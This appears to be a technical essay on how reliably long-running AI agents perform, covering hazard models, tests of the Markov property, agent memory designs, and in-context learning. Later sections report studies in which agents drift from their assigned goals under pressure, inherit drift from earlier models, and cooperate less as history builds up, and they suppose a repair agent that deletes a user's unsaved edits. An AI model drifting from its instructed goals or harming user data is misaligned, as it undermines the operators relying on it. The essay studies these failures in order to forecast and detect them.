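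In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. They conclude that reliability declines faster than it would if the risk of failure stayed constant, and suggest that one error tends to lead to others.

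Their own figures mostly suggest the opposite. They treat "long" tasks, of 30 to 120 minutes, as about four times the length of short ones. If the hazard were constant, a model's success rate on long tasks would then be the fourth power of its rate on short ones. Eight of the ten models did better than that. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, should have succeeded 30% of the time but did so 63% of the time. The long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and all ten models beat the prediction when it uses the sixth power.

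Human time is also a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes. Khanal and colleagues report that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. The average score, which includes partial credit for unfinished work, fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on the longest ones in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The hazard per human minute therefore depends heavily on the kind of task.

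They also recorded a "meltdown" when an agent's choice of tools suddenly became disorderly during a run. For DeepSeek V3, this happened in 4% of runs on short tasks and 19% on the longest, where it typically occurred around step 17. Longer runs have more steps at which a meltdown can occur, so the risk per step did not necessarily rise. The model with the most meltdowns was also among the most successful, which suggests that some recorded meltdowns were ambitious exploration rather than real trouble. Giving agents a notebook for long tasks helped none of the ten models and made six worse.

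In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) varied the number of steps directly. Nine models carried out sequences of simple operations, such as updating account balances, or followed a hidden chain of links with one tool call per link. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve with a constant chance of success per step fitted best of the three types of curve Mittal compared. But in the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and Mittal concludes that the risk of failure rises during a run.

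Falling accuracy during a run does not show that the risk of failure is rising, because agents in these tasks rarely recovered from an error. Even with a constant 2% chance of going wrong at each step and no recovery, the share of runs that are still correct falls to 82% after 10 steps and 55% after 30.

The tool-calling task gives better evidence of a rising hazard. GPT-4o-mini completed every four-link chain but only 20% of the eight-link chains. If the hazard were constant, a 20% success rate at eight links would imply 45% at four. Either the risk rises between the two lengths or the model reaches a limit on how much it can keep track of. Judging by the scores, though, each length may have had only about 15 runs, and one model did better at 16 links than at 4.

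Mittal also found that success declined faster when the agent saw only a shortened history, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns helped. The results probably differ because shortening the history helps when the deleted text mainly contains mistakes and hurts when the agent still needs it.

The study is a poor basis for predicting current agents because its models include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and its projections for well-known benchmarks are inconsistent with its own law. Mittal gives an average success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on tasks of 8 steps, but under the law it would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. For 100 steps, Mittal projects 24%, but the law gives practically zero.

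### Easy and hard tasks in the same average

METR's analysis and *Beyond pass@1* compare tasks of different lengths, while the other studies mostly examine what happens during a run or after a failed attempt. The two kinds of evidence can show opposite trends without contradicting each other, because averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the risk of failure appear to fall.

Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.01 per step and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.10. At the start the average hazard is 0.055. After 20 steps, 82% of the runs on easy tasks have survived but only 12% of those on hard tasks. Easy tasks now make up 87% of the surviving runs, and the average hazard has dropped to

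0.87 × 0.01 + 0.13 × 0.10 ≈ 0.022

No task has become any safer. The hard tasks have mostly dropped out.

The average hazard can fall even if every task becomes more dangerous. If both hazards grow by 2% at each step, they are about 50% larger after 20 steps, but the average still falls from 0.055 to about 0.027.

Ord had already pointed out in 2025, in a footnote, that this effect could hide a constant hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes the point exact. If β is 1 or less, METR's log-logistic curve is always compatible with a constant hazard on every task. The case β = 1 is easy to check. Let λ be the hazard per minute, and let it vary across tasks with an exponential distribution of mean 1/T. The average success rate on tasks of length t is

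∫ T e^(−Tλ) e^(−λt) dλ = T / (T + t) = 1 / (1 + t/T)

which is METR's curve. The same is true of any Weibull curve with κ below 1. So Hamilton's result does not show that the hazard falls during a task, and Ord's reason for giving up the constant hazard was weaker than it seemed. Zhao also proves that the curves are compatible with hazards that *rise* within every task, however precisely METR measures them.

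A mixture of easy and hard tasks is itself a Markov chain with two working states, "easy" and "hard", and a run never moves between them. Task difficulty is part of the full state, but an observer who records only "still working" cannot see it.

### What repeated runs add

METR ran each agent several times on most tasks, and Zhao uses these repetitions to check whether the hazard changes within a task. Zhao looks for the length at which the chance that one run succeeds equals the chance that two runs of a shorter length on the same task both succeed. If the hazard is constant within each task, that length is twice the shorter one, whatever the mixture of tasks. In the example with hazards of 0.01 and 0.10, a single 40-step run has a 34% chance of succeeding, the same as the chance that two 20-step runs on the same task both succeed.

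If the hazard rises during a task, one run becomes as risky as the pair before it is twice as long. If the hazard falls, it has to be more than twice as long. In Zhao's model the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, and the ratio of the two lengths is 2^(1/k). Converted to this ratio, the results for four of the newest models in the data, with 95% intervals, are:

| Model | 50% horizon | Ratio of lengths (2 = constant hazard) |
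|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.28 (1.16 to 1.47) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 1.45 (1.23 to 1.89) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 1.45 (1.22 to 1.90) |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 1.36 (1.15 to 1.98) |

All four ratios are below 2, which suggests a rising hazard. In Zhao's main analyses, no model's interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard.

The evidence that the hazard rises is less secure. Runs launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server, that makes their results agree, and this agreement can look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. In METR's older data, all five frontier models still showed a rising hazard. In the newer data, three of the five models with enough such pairs did, and the interval for Opus 4.6 just included a constant hazard. When Zhao used only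 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten frontier models in the newer data showed a clear rise.

The method also assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, two runs of the same task would always have the same outcome. The ratio would then be 1 and Zhao's formula would give an infinite k, even if the risk of failure did not rise during any run. Zhao accepts that the results may mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it.

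The two explanations lead an operator to different decisions. Suppose a run has lasted 20 steps without failing. If the pooled hazard fell because hard tasks dropped out, the run is probably on an easy task, and the operator can expect a low risk for the next steps. That low risk won't carry over when the agent starts a new task. Restarting the agent on the same task wouldn't help, since the task would be just as hard. If the risk instead rises because mistakes accumulate in the context, a restart with a fresh context could lower it.

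Zhao suggests stopping the same task at several different lengths and running each version many times, so that the length changes while the difficulty stays fixed. An operator could run a similar test by saving checkpoints of the repair agent after 50, 100 and 200 steps, then starting half the runs from each checkpoint with the saved context and half with an empty one. If later checkpoints led to more failures only in the runs with saved context, the accumulated context would be the likely cause.

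## How to tell whether the visible state is enough

Restarting an agent from checkpoints shows whether its accumulated context affects the risk of failure. An analyst who has only logs can run a more general test by checking whether the agent's history helps predict the next step even when the current visible state is known. If it does, the visible state omits something that matters, and a Markov chain built on it may give wrong forecasts.

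To test whether the visible state is enough, the analyst takes all the steps with the same visible state, sorts them by what came before, and compares what came next.

### Finding the hidden note

Take the repair agent with the misleading note, which halves its chance of success at each On track step and doubles its chance of getting stuck. An observer who records only the labels can sort the On track steps by the label before them. Leaving out the first step of each run, 1,000 runs give on average:

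| Label before On track | Number of steps | Next label is Success | Next label is Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 7,083 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Stuck | 250 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

An agent that has just left Stuck always has the note, while one that was already On track has it a fifth of the time. If the labels had the Markov property, the two rows would differ only by noise. The 0.04 gap in the chance of success is almost three standard errors, so 1,000 runs would usually reveal it. With 100 runs, the second row would contain only about 25 steps, probably too few to reveal the gap.

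Sorting the same steps by whether the run has *ever* been stuck works much better. The chances of success are then 0.05 and 0.10, a gap of more than seven standard errors. How well a test works therefore depends on which features of the past the analyst gives it.

The analyst cannot fix the state here by adding earlier labels one at a time until the test finds no difference. However many On track labels in a row the state contains, the chance of success is still 0.05 if the label just before them was Stuck and 0.09 if it was On track. But longer sequences are rarer. With ten On track labels, 1,000 runs contain only about 58 cases with Stuck just before, and the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The analyst would stop adding labels because there was too little data to detect the difference, even though the state still omitted the note.

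### A test for richer logs

Simple counting fails when each step consists of many measurements, because no two steps match exactly. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for such data. One model predicts the next state from the present state and action, and another predicts the previous state and action from the present ones. If the present contains everything relevant, the two models' errors are unrelated, so their product averages zero. The test computes this average for many random functions of the data and for several gaps between past and future, then rejects the Markov property if the largest average is too big to be chance.

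The expected product is zero as long as at least one predictor is right, so imperfect machine learning is less likely to cause false alarms. But the test assumes that the agent chooses its actions from the current state alone. An agent that reads old notes breaks this assumption, so a rejection may come from memory in the agent or in the environment. A forecaster can accept this ambiguity because the visible state is inadequate in both cases.

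Shi and colleagues also use the test to choose a state. They start with the latest measurements and add earlier ones until the test no longer rejects. If it still rejects when they reach a preset limit on history, they conclude that the process is partially observable. They tried this on eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes, with blood glucose, food and exercise as the state and insulin as the action. For one to four hours of history, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. With a cutoff of 0.01, the procedure stopped at four hours.

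Of the ten history lengths tested, four hours also produced the treatment policy with the best estimated value, at −52.6 compared with −90.8 for one hour. This is modest support, because eight hours did almost as well (−54.9) and there were only six patients. With a cutoff of 0.1, the procedure would not have stopped at four hours.

Shi and colleagues also simulated a problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and an agent that listens hears the correct side 70% of the time. Adding past observations to the state never makes this process exactly Markov, no matter how many are added. With a cutoff of 0.1, their test rejected the Markov assumption well over half the time in almost all settings, but it became less powerful as they added earlier observations, as in the repair example. When they included the tiger's true position in the state, false alarms stayed close to the intended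 rate. TraceToChain's order test, by comparison, checks only one extra step back.

### A score for the size of the violation

A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a violation, not its size. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score between 0 and 1 for the size. An analyst computes it as follows:

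1. Train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the next observation from the present observation and action. Keep its errors.
2. On the first 70% of the data, fit two linear models to those errors. One uses only the present observation and action, and the other also uses those of the two previous steps.
3. On the remaining 30%, compare the mean squared errors of the two models, E₁ without history and E₂ with it.

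The Markov Violation Score is (E₁ − E₂) / E₁, or zero if that value is negative. A score of 0.4 means that adding two steps of history removes 40% of the error that the model without history leaves.

Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks with up to three learning algorithms each, for 16 combinations in all. The observations contained noise that carried over from one step to the next to varying degrees. The score should have risen as the carry-over increased. It rose in 7 combinations, fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in one. The best results came from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 observed quantities, where the rank correlation between carry-over and score reached 0.78.

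Mysore attributes the wrong results to the random forest learning the noise pattern itself, which left nothing for the linear models to find. This should happen mostly when there are few observed quantities and the agent moves very regularly. But the number of observed quantities doesn't reliably predict wrong results. CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, has only four and gave correct results with both algorithms. Walker2d has 17, and the score fell with one of its three algorithms.

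The score was more useful in another CartPole experiment, where it rose from 0 to 0.42 when Mysore hid the velocities and left only the positions visible. A policy that used only the present observation earned an average reward of 43. One that also received the two previous observations earned 500, the same as with the velocities visible, because velocity can be worked out from recent positions.

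With the velocities hidden but actions chosen at random, the score was only 0.002. The history dependence found in logs therefore varies with the policy that produced them, so an operator should test logs from the agent whose behaviour they want to forecast.

Even a correct score can make a violation look unimportant. Suppose an analyst predicts whether the repair agent will move from On track to Success at its next step. Knowing about the misleading note reduces the squared error by at most about 0.5%, a score of 0.005, because the outcome of any single step is mostly chance. But the note lowers the agent's chance of eventual success from 0.75 to 0.50, because its small effect applies at every step.

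### What a passed test leaves open

No test can detect dependence on an event that the logs do not contain. Suppose the agent overwrites its own instructions in one run out of 1,000, and that this changes everything it does afterwards. There is a 61% chance that a set of 500 runs would include no such run. The logs would then pass any test of the Markov property, whether the agent always recovers from the event or always fails. Logs with a few such runs would help only a little, since the analyst would have to estimate the agent's later behaviour from those few.

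Mysore gives no formal error rates for the score, so a score of zero does not bound how much the history could matter. Shi and colleagues prove that their test's false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the data grow. This limits how often an analyst rejects an adequate state, but a forecaster worries more about accepting a state that leaves out relevant history.

The test can fail even if the agent remembers nothing. When the runs mix easy and hard tasks, a run that got stuck earlier is more likely to be on a hard task, so its history helps predict what it does next. Repeating the test on many runs of the same task would rule out this explanation.

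### A state that is sufficient by design

Instead of searching logs for a sufficient state, a developer can build the agent around one. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a state has to do. A summary of the history is an *information state* if, for every history and every action, it gives

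- the same expected reward at the next step as the whole history would, and
- the same probabilities for its own next value.

The whole history is always a sufficient state, and so is the belief state of a POMDP. Sometimes a much simpler summary is enough. In one example, a machine gradually wears out, and the agent can see its condition only by stopping to inspect it. The machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then are enough. For the repair agent, the visible label and whether the note is present are enough.

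Planning with an information state gives the same best value as planning with the full history. For an *approximate* information state, the expected reward may be off by up to ε and the distribution of the summary's next value by up to δ in total variation distance. If V is the difference between the highest and lowest values computed from the summary, the resulting policy falls short of the best history-dependent policy by at most

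2(ε + γδV) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, V = 1 and both errors equal to 0.001, the bound is about 0.4. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a summary that is almost perfect at each step could in the worst case lose 40% of the largest possible value.

The two errors must stay within their limits for every history. Subramanian and colleagues show how a program can learn a summary from data by reducing its average error, but the error can still be large after a rare sequence of events. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a bound on the loss in worst-case performance, which is closer to what an operator worried about disasters needs, though its reinforcement learning example is a toy problem.

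### Agents that carry a fixed-size state

Reasoning models normally keep all their earlier reasoning in the context. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work in chunks of 8,000 tokens instead. After each chunk, the program deletes the context and starts a new one containing the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning, and the last 4,000 tokens of the chunk. Reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, so the model learns to put whatever it will need later near the end of each chunk.

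With five chunks, the model could think for 24,000 tokens. On mathematics competitions it did at least as well as the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in context. It also kept improving when the researchers let it think for up to 128,000 tokens, while the ordinary version levelled off. Training with a fixed-size context also takes less compute. The researchers estimate that training with an average of about 96,000 tokens of thinking would take 7 months on a single H100 chip, compared with 27 months for the ordinary method.

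The size of the carried-over text matters. Chunks of 4,000 tokens worked almost as well as chunks of 8,000, but chunks of 2,000 made the model less accurate throughout training. Aghajohari and colleagues also gave crosswords to larger models that had not been trained in this method. A solver has to remember every word already in the grid, and the method's limits showed when the program deleted some of those words.

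In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to web research. In each round, the model sees the question, a report of its findings so far, its last action and its result. It rewrites the report and chooses another action, and the program discards everything else. The context stays within 40,000 tokens however long the run is. On six benchmarks, this agent scored on average 12.6 percentage points higher than an agent that kept its whole history, even though the second agent had the same training data and a larger context of 64,000 tokens.

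Chen and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rounds on 200 hard web-search questions. Accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of 2 rounds to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048. (The paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%.) The agent used only 80 rounds on average at the highest limit, so the result provides little evidence about runs of 2,000 rounds.

These gains don't necessarily contradict Mittal's finding that success declines faster when agents see a shortened history. IterResearch's model learns to write its own report, while an agent whose old text is cut off by a fixed rule has no chance to save what it needs.

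Showing a model the current state can help even when the history already determines that state. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The model had to choose each move without reasoning first. It solved 76% of puzzles when it saw only the current board, 57% when it also saw all the earlier boards and moves, and 2% when it saw only the starting board and the moves. The starting board and the moves determine the current board, so even in the last case the model had the information it needed but had trouble using it.

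In these tests, a separate model predicted the board after each move. If that model errs with probability at most p per move, Yuan and Xie's bound on the loss includes a term of 2H³p for a task of H moves. With H = 100 and p = 1 in 10,000, this term is 200, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. An agent's own record of the state can become inaccurate, and the theory gives little assurance that the errors stay harmless over long runs.

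### Memory that keeps only what decisions need

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) treats an agent's memory as lossy compression that discards details that do not affect decisions. For a given question, two histories can share a memory entry at a loss of at most ε if some single action is within ε of the best for both, regardless of how similar the histories look.

Even if every pair of histories can share a memory entry, the whole group may not be able to. Suppose there are three histories and three actions, and each action works well for a different two of the histories but badly for the third. Any two histories can share an entry, but all three can't because no single action works well for all of them. Deciding whether a given number of entries can keep the loss below a set limit is NP-complete, so the paper's method, DeMem, uses a heuristic. It gives the agent a fixed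 number of entries and separates histories only when the data show that they need different actions.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, DeMem retrieved 83% of the relevant evidence, while retrieval by similarity of description found 66% under the same budget. Similarity of description only weakly predicted whether two pieces of history could share a slot (rank correlation 0.10).

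### Whether a good summary also predicts rare failures

In *The Markovian Thinker*, the model's only input for each chunk is the text at its start, and it uses no outside tools. These starting texts therefore form a Markov chain, and an observer who reads one has all the information that can affect the next chunk, including any information about a coming failure. But there are too many possible texts to list, so the observer has to group them into a few visible states. Whether those groups have the Markov property is again an open question.

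For agents that use tools, even the full text may not be enough. Chen and colleagues assume that the result of an action depends only on the action, which is reasonable for most web searches. But a repair agent's test results also depend on the files on its disk. Suppose that by its sixth restart the agent has damaged some shared settings, so restarting now fails with probability 0.10 instead of 0.05. Restarting is still better than pushing on, which fails with probability 0.20, so the agent can leave the damage out of its summary and still choose the best action. However, an observer who relies on that summary can't tell that the risk of a failed restart has doubled.

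*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* describes a memory that makes this kind of omission deliberately, distinguishing two situations only if they require different actions. An information state is a stricter standard because it must also predict the reward. If the reward is 1 for Success and 0 otherwise, an information state must give the correct probability of Success, so it has to distinguish the damaged settings from the intact ones.

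An information state still need not predict anything that doesn't affect the reward. Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which the state has two independent parts and the reward depends on only one of them. That part is an information state by itself, although it gives no information about the other. If the repair agent's reward ignores the user's unsaved edits, a summary can contain everything the agent needs to fix programs without helping to predict whether the agent will delete those edits.

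Training also does little to make the agent record facts that rarely matter, because forgetting them barely lowers its average score. High benchmark scores for agents with fixed-size summaries are therefore weak evidence that the summaries would help predict rare failures.

An operator can instead choose a summary that predicts a particular failure. In Subramanian and colleagues' definition, the "reward" can be any quantity that depends on the run, so the operator can set it to 1 when the agent deletes unsaved edits and 0 otherwise. The summary must then contain enough information to predict deletions and its own next value. It might need to record whether unsaved edits exist and how often the agent has restarted. But if the failure happens in one of every 1,000 runs, each 1,000 steps long, then by the simple bound on how errors add up, predicting it takes one-step errors well below one in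 a million.

A fixed-size summary also makes checkpoints simpler, because the operator has to save only the summary and the disk. The operator can then estimate the risk of failure by starting runs from a checkpoint and measuring the share that fail, even if nobody knows which sentence in the summary or which file on the disk is responsible.

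## Whether an agent with frozen weights keeps the same policy

Frozen weights produce the same probabilities for the next output when given the same text, which is why an agent can be restarted from a checkpoint. But the text changes during a run, so an observer may see the agent handle the same situation differently in its fourth week than in its first. Whether that counts as a new policy depends on what "fixed" means.

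### Two senses of "fixed"

Write x for the visible situation, such as Stuck, and z for the contents of the agent's context and memory. The weights, the harness and the sampling settings determine a probability π(a | x, z) for every action a. As long as none of them changes, this rule stays the same for the whole deployment. An observer who records only x sees an average over the memories that agents happen to have at step t:

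π̄ₜ(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x at step t) π(a | x, z)

The average changes whenever the mix of memories changes, even though π does not.

Suppose the repair agent restarts 90% of the time when it is Stuck with an empty notes file, but only 30% of the time when the file contains a note favouring persistence. In the first week no agent has the note, and a month later 80% of them do. The observed restart rate when Stuck falls from 90% to 42%. Each agent still responds the same way to the same notes, so an engineer can correctly call the policy unchanged. An operator who sees the restart rate fall can also correctly call it changed, but the operator's forecast will be wrong unless it takes the note into account.

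The operator can check whether accumulated text changed the agent's behavior by restoring an early context and memory and sampling the next action many times. If the restart rate returns to 90%, the accumulated text caused the change. Otherwise something else changed, such as the model version or the harness.

### Learning without changing the weights

A network with frozen weights can get better at a task as its context fills with past attempts and their rewards, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced a way to train a network to do this. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm first learns many separate tasks, and the researchers record its whole history on each one, from early failures to later successes. They then train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict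 each action in these histories from everything before it.

The actions in the histories improve over time, so a network that predicts them accurately must produce a slightly better policy than the one in its context. On a new task, it keeps improving on its own earlier attempts without any change to its weights. It also needed less data to learn than the algorithm it copied. In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict action values as well as the best action, which helped most when the recorded attempts were poor.

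Ordinary language models can improve in a similar way without being trained on such histories. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a numerical reward after each response, then prompted it again with all its earlier responses and rewards. The responses improved as the context grew, even when the model itself supplied the rewards. Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning emerges while the model is in use.

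If a model learns from the rewards in its context, false rewards should ruin the effect. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, saw up to ten of its past attempts. These came with their true rewards, with reversed rewards that gave the best attempts the lowest scores, with random numbers as rewards, or with no rewards. The model improved by nearly the same amount in every condition, though reversed rewards made it slightly worse on the programming problems.

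A second test gave each of six models a fixed set of five past attempts. True rewards beat random rewards, reversed rewards and no context at all in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In 213, the past attempts did not help. The figure of 14 somewhat understates the effect of rewards, because Kwon and colleagues count ties as evidence that reward made no difference, including ties where both versions solve the problem.

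Kwon and colleagues' measurements of copying are more informative. Without seeing any past attempts, the model happened to reproduce one of ten stored programs in 16% of its answers. When it saw all ten without rewards, the share rose to 34%, and it became more likely to repeat the worst program as well as the best. Showing the true rewards shifted its choices toward better programs, but the researchers estimated that this effect was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing the program at all.

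The disagreement matters for forecasting because the two sides predict opposite changes in behaviour. A repair agent with five failed patches in its context would become less likely to try the same idea again if the model learned from reward, but more likely to if it mostly imitates what it has seen. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of imitation when they showed the reasoning models incorrect solutions. Kwon and colleagues tested only raw records of attempts, though, and a harness can make much better use of rewards by processing them outside the model. *TextualRL* (2026), for example, compares several runs of the same task, uses the comparison to edit the agent's instructions, and keeps edits that do well on separate validation tasks. Across six benchmarks, this gave each of five frozen models a higher average score than the competing methods did.

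### MemRL

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, also move the learning out of the model, into its external memory. Each memory entry contains a request, a record of what the agent did about it, and a number Q that estimates how useful the entry is. For a new request, the program first finds entries with similar requests. It then ranks those by a score that gives equal weight to similarity and to Q, and puts the top few in the context. After the task, each entry it used gets the update

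Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the change. With α = 0.1, a success moves an entry from 0.50 to 0.55. The agent also writes a summary of the new attempt to memory. Formally, its policy has the same form as in Wang's Stateful Reflective Decision Process.

The agent went through each set of tasks ten times. These are its success rates on the last pass:

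| Tasks | Model | No memory | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | GPT-4o | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Operating system | GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| Database | GPT-4o mini | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 94.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3 Pro | 35.7% | 57.0% |

The average rose from 63.1% to 77.2%. Some of this gain came from repeating the same tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, an agent that could use only its earlier attempts at the same question did as well as one that could use its whole memory.

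New tasks are a better test. Zhang and colleagues froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it had never seen, excluding the exam questions. The average success rate was 79.4%, compared with 70.9% without memory. Retrieving memories by similarity alone reached 76.5%, so the learned values account for about a third of the gain.

They also prove that the expected value of Q converges to the entry's true average reward if the model stays frozen and the mix of tasks does not change. Q itself keeps fluctuating, with a long-run variance of at most α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward. With α = 0.1 and an entry that leads to success half the time, the standard deviation can reach about 0.11. Two entries with true values of 0.55 and 0.60 would then often be ranked in the wrong order, and the agent's choices would keep changing after its average score had levelled off.

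Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as a guarantee against forgetting. In practice, the agent had previously solved about 4% of the tasks it failed on a given pass, compared with 5% for the best competing method. An operator who prefers stable behaviour to further gains can freeze the memory, as the researchers did in the test on new tasks. The retrieval rule is then as fixed as the weights.

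### When more memory makes agents less cooperative

Accumulated history can also make behaviour worse. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. The agents played up to 500 rounds and knew that another round was very likely to follow. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

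In 18 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four games, cooperation fell as the visible history got longer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two past rounds visible and 21% with 80. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51% to under 10%. The other ten combinations stayed cooperative.

An agent that can see 80 rounds starts with an empty history, which fills up as it plays. A five-round test would therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in round 200. Long histories also made some results less repeatable. With 80 visible rounds, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in one game had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between repetitions, compared with 0.2 points with two. Liu and colleagues suggest that an early defection, which may happen by chance, provokes retaliation that stays in view for many rounds.

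An agent that saw two rounds of history also played against one that saw 80. Both had the same weights, yet in the Trust Game Llama-4-Scout cooperated 28 percentage points less often when it saw the longer history. This comes close to directly demonstrating the difference between the two senses of "fixed".

A long history differs from a short one in both length and content. To separate the effects of the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the Trust Game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though it recovered less when they left more real rounds in place. A long prompt alone therefore does not prevent cooperation. Length may still have an effect, but testing for one would require varying the length while keeping the content equally cooperative. The models could have been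 reasoning about their partner or imitating the 78 invented examples of cooperation, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

Explicit reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning made the most difference for Llama-3.3-70B, the model with 80 rounds visible always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite for self-conditioning in their addition task, where extended reasoning protected models from the effects of their earlier mistakes. This may be because a partner's past defections are a reason to expect another, while a wrong sum is irrelevant to looking up the next number. All seven models in the games have open weights and none was at the frontier, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

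### Goal drift

An agent may also gradually depart from the goal in its instructions, which is called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. For example, the agent had instructions to minimise carbon emissions, while news articles and emails from investors put pressure on it to make more money. The drift score measures how much the share of the budget invested according to the goal falls under this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

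When the four models were assigned to make a profit but pressured to cut emissions, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 trading quarters. Describing the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the agent first pursued a temporary goal that it was supposed to drop after a certain point. Most models drifted more the longer they had pursued it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always went back to buying the right stocks, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest setting it sometimes kept a few of the old ones.

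To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues changed the content of the temporary phase. Replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length greatly reduced drift in almost all cases. They also replaced the agent's messages with random strings, so that the context contained many examples of useless replies, and drift increased with the number of examples. Both results suggest that models copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, although most of the correlations in the second test were not statistically significant.

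Newer models resist this kind of pressure well when they start a run from the beginning. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test with models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the newer models drifted in 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning mostly moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it within ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across all the takeover tests.

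These models also inherited a portfolio. In one test, many of them spent new money correctly but did not sell the stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. Clearer instructions to sell solved the problem for GPT-5-mini. The main takeover test also used only one run by GPT-4o mini. A similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

The practical danger for an operator comes from replacing the repair agent's model partway through a long job while keeping the transcript, the notes and the disk. Tests of the new model on fresh tasks would not show how it behaves with a history it would never have produced.

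### Models left to talk to each other

Without a task, a model's behaviour can settle into a characteristic pattern. For its system card on Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's safety and behaviour, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model. Nearly all soon turned to the subject of consciousness. By the end of most conversations, the copies were expressing gratitude and cosmic unity, often with emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role.

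The end state depends on the model. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations:

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

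The spiritual pattern disappeared completely from the 4.5 generation onward, so knowing one model's end state is a poor guide to its successor's.

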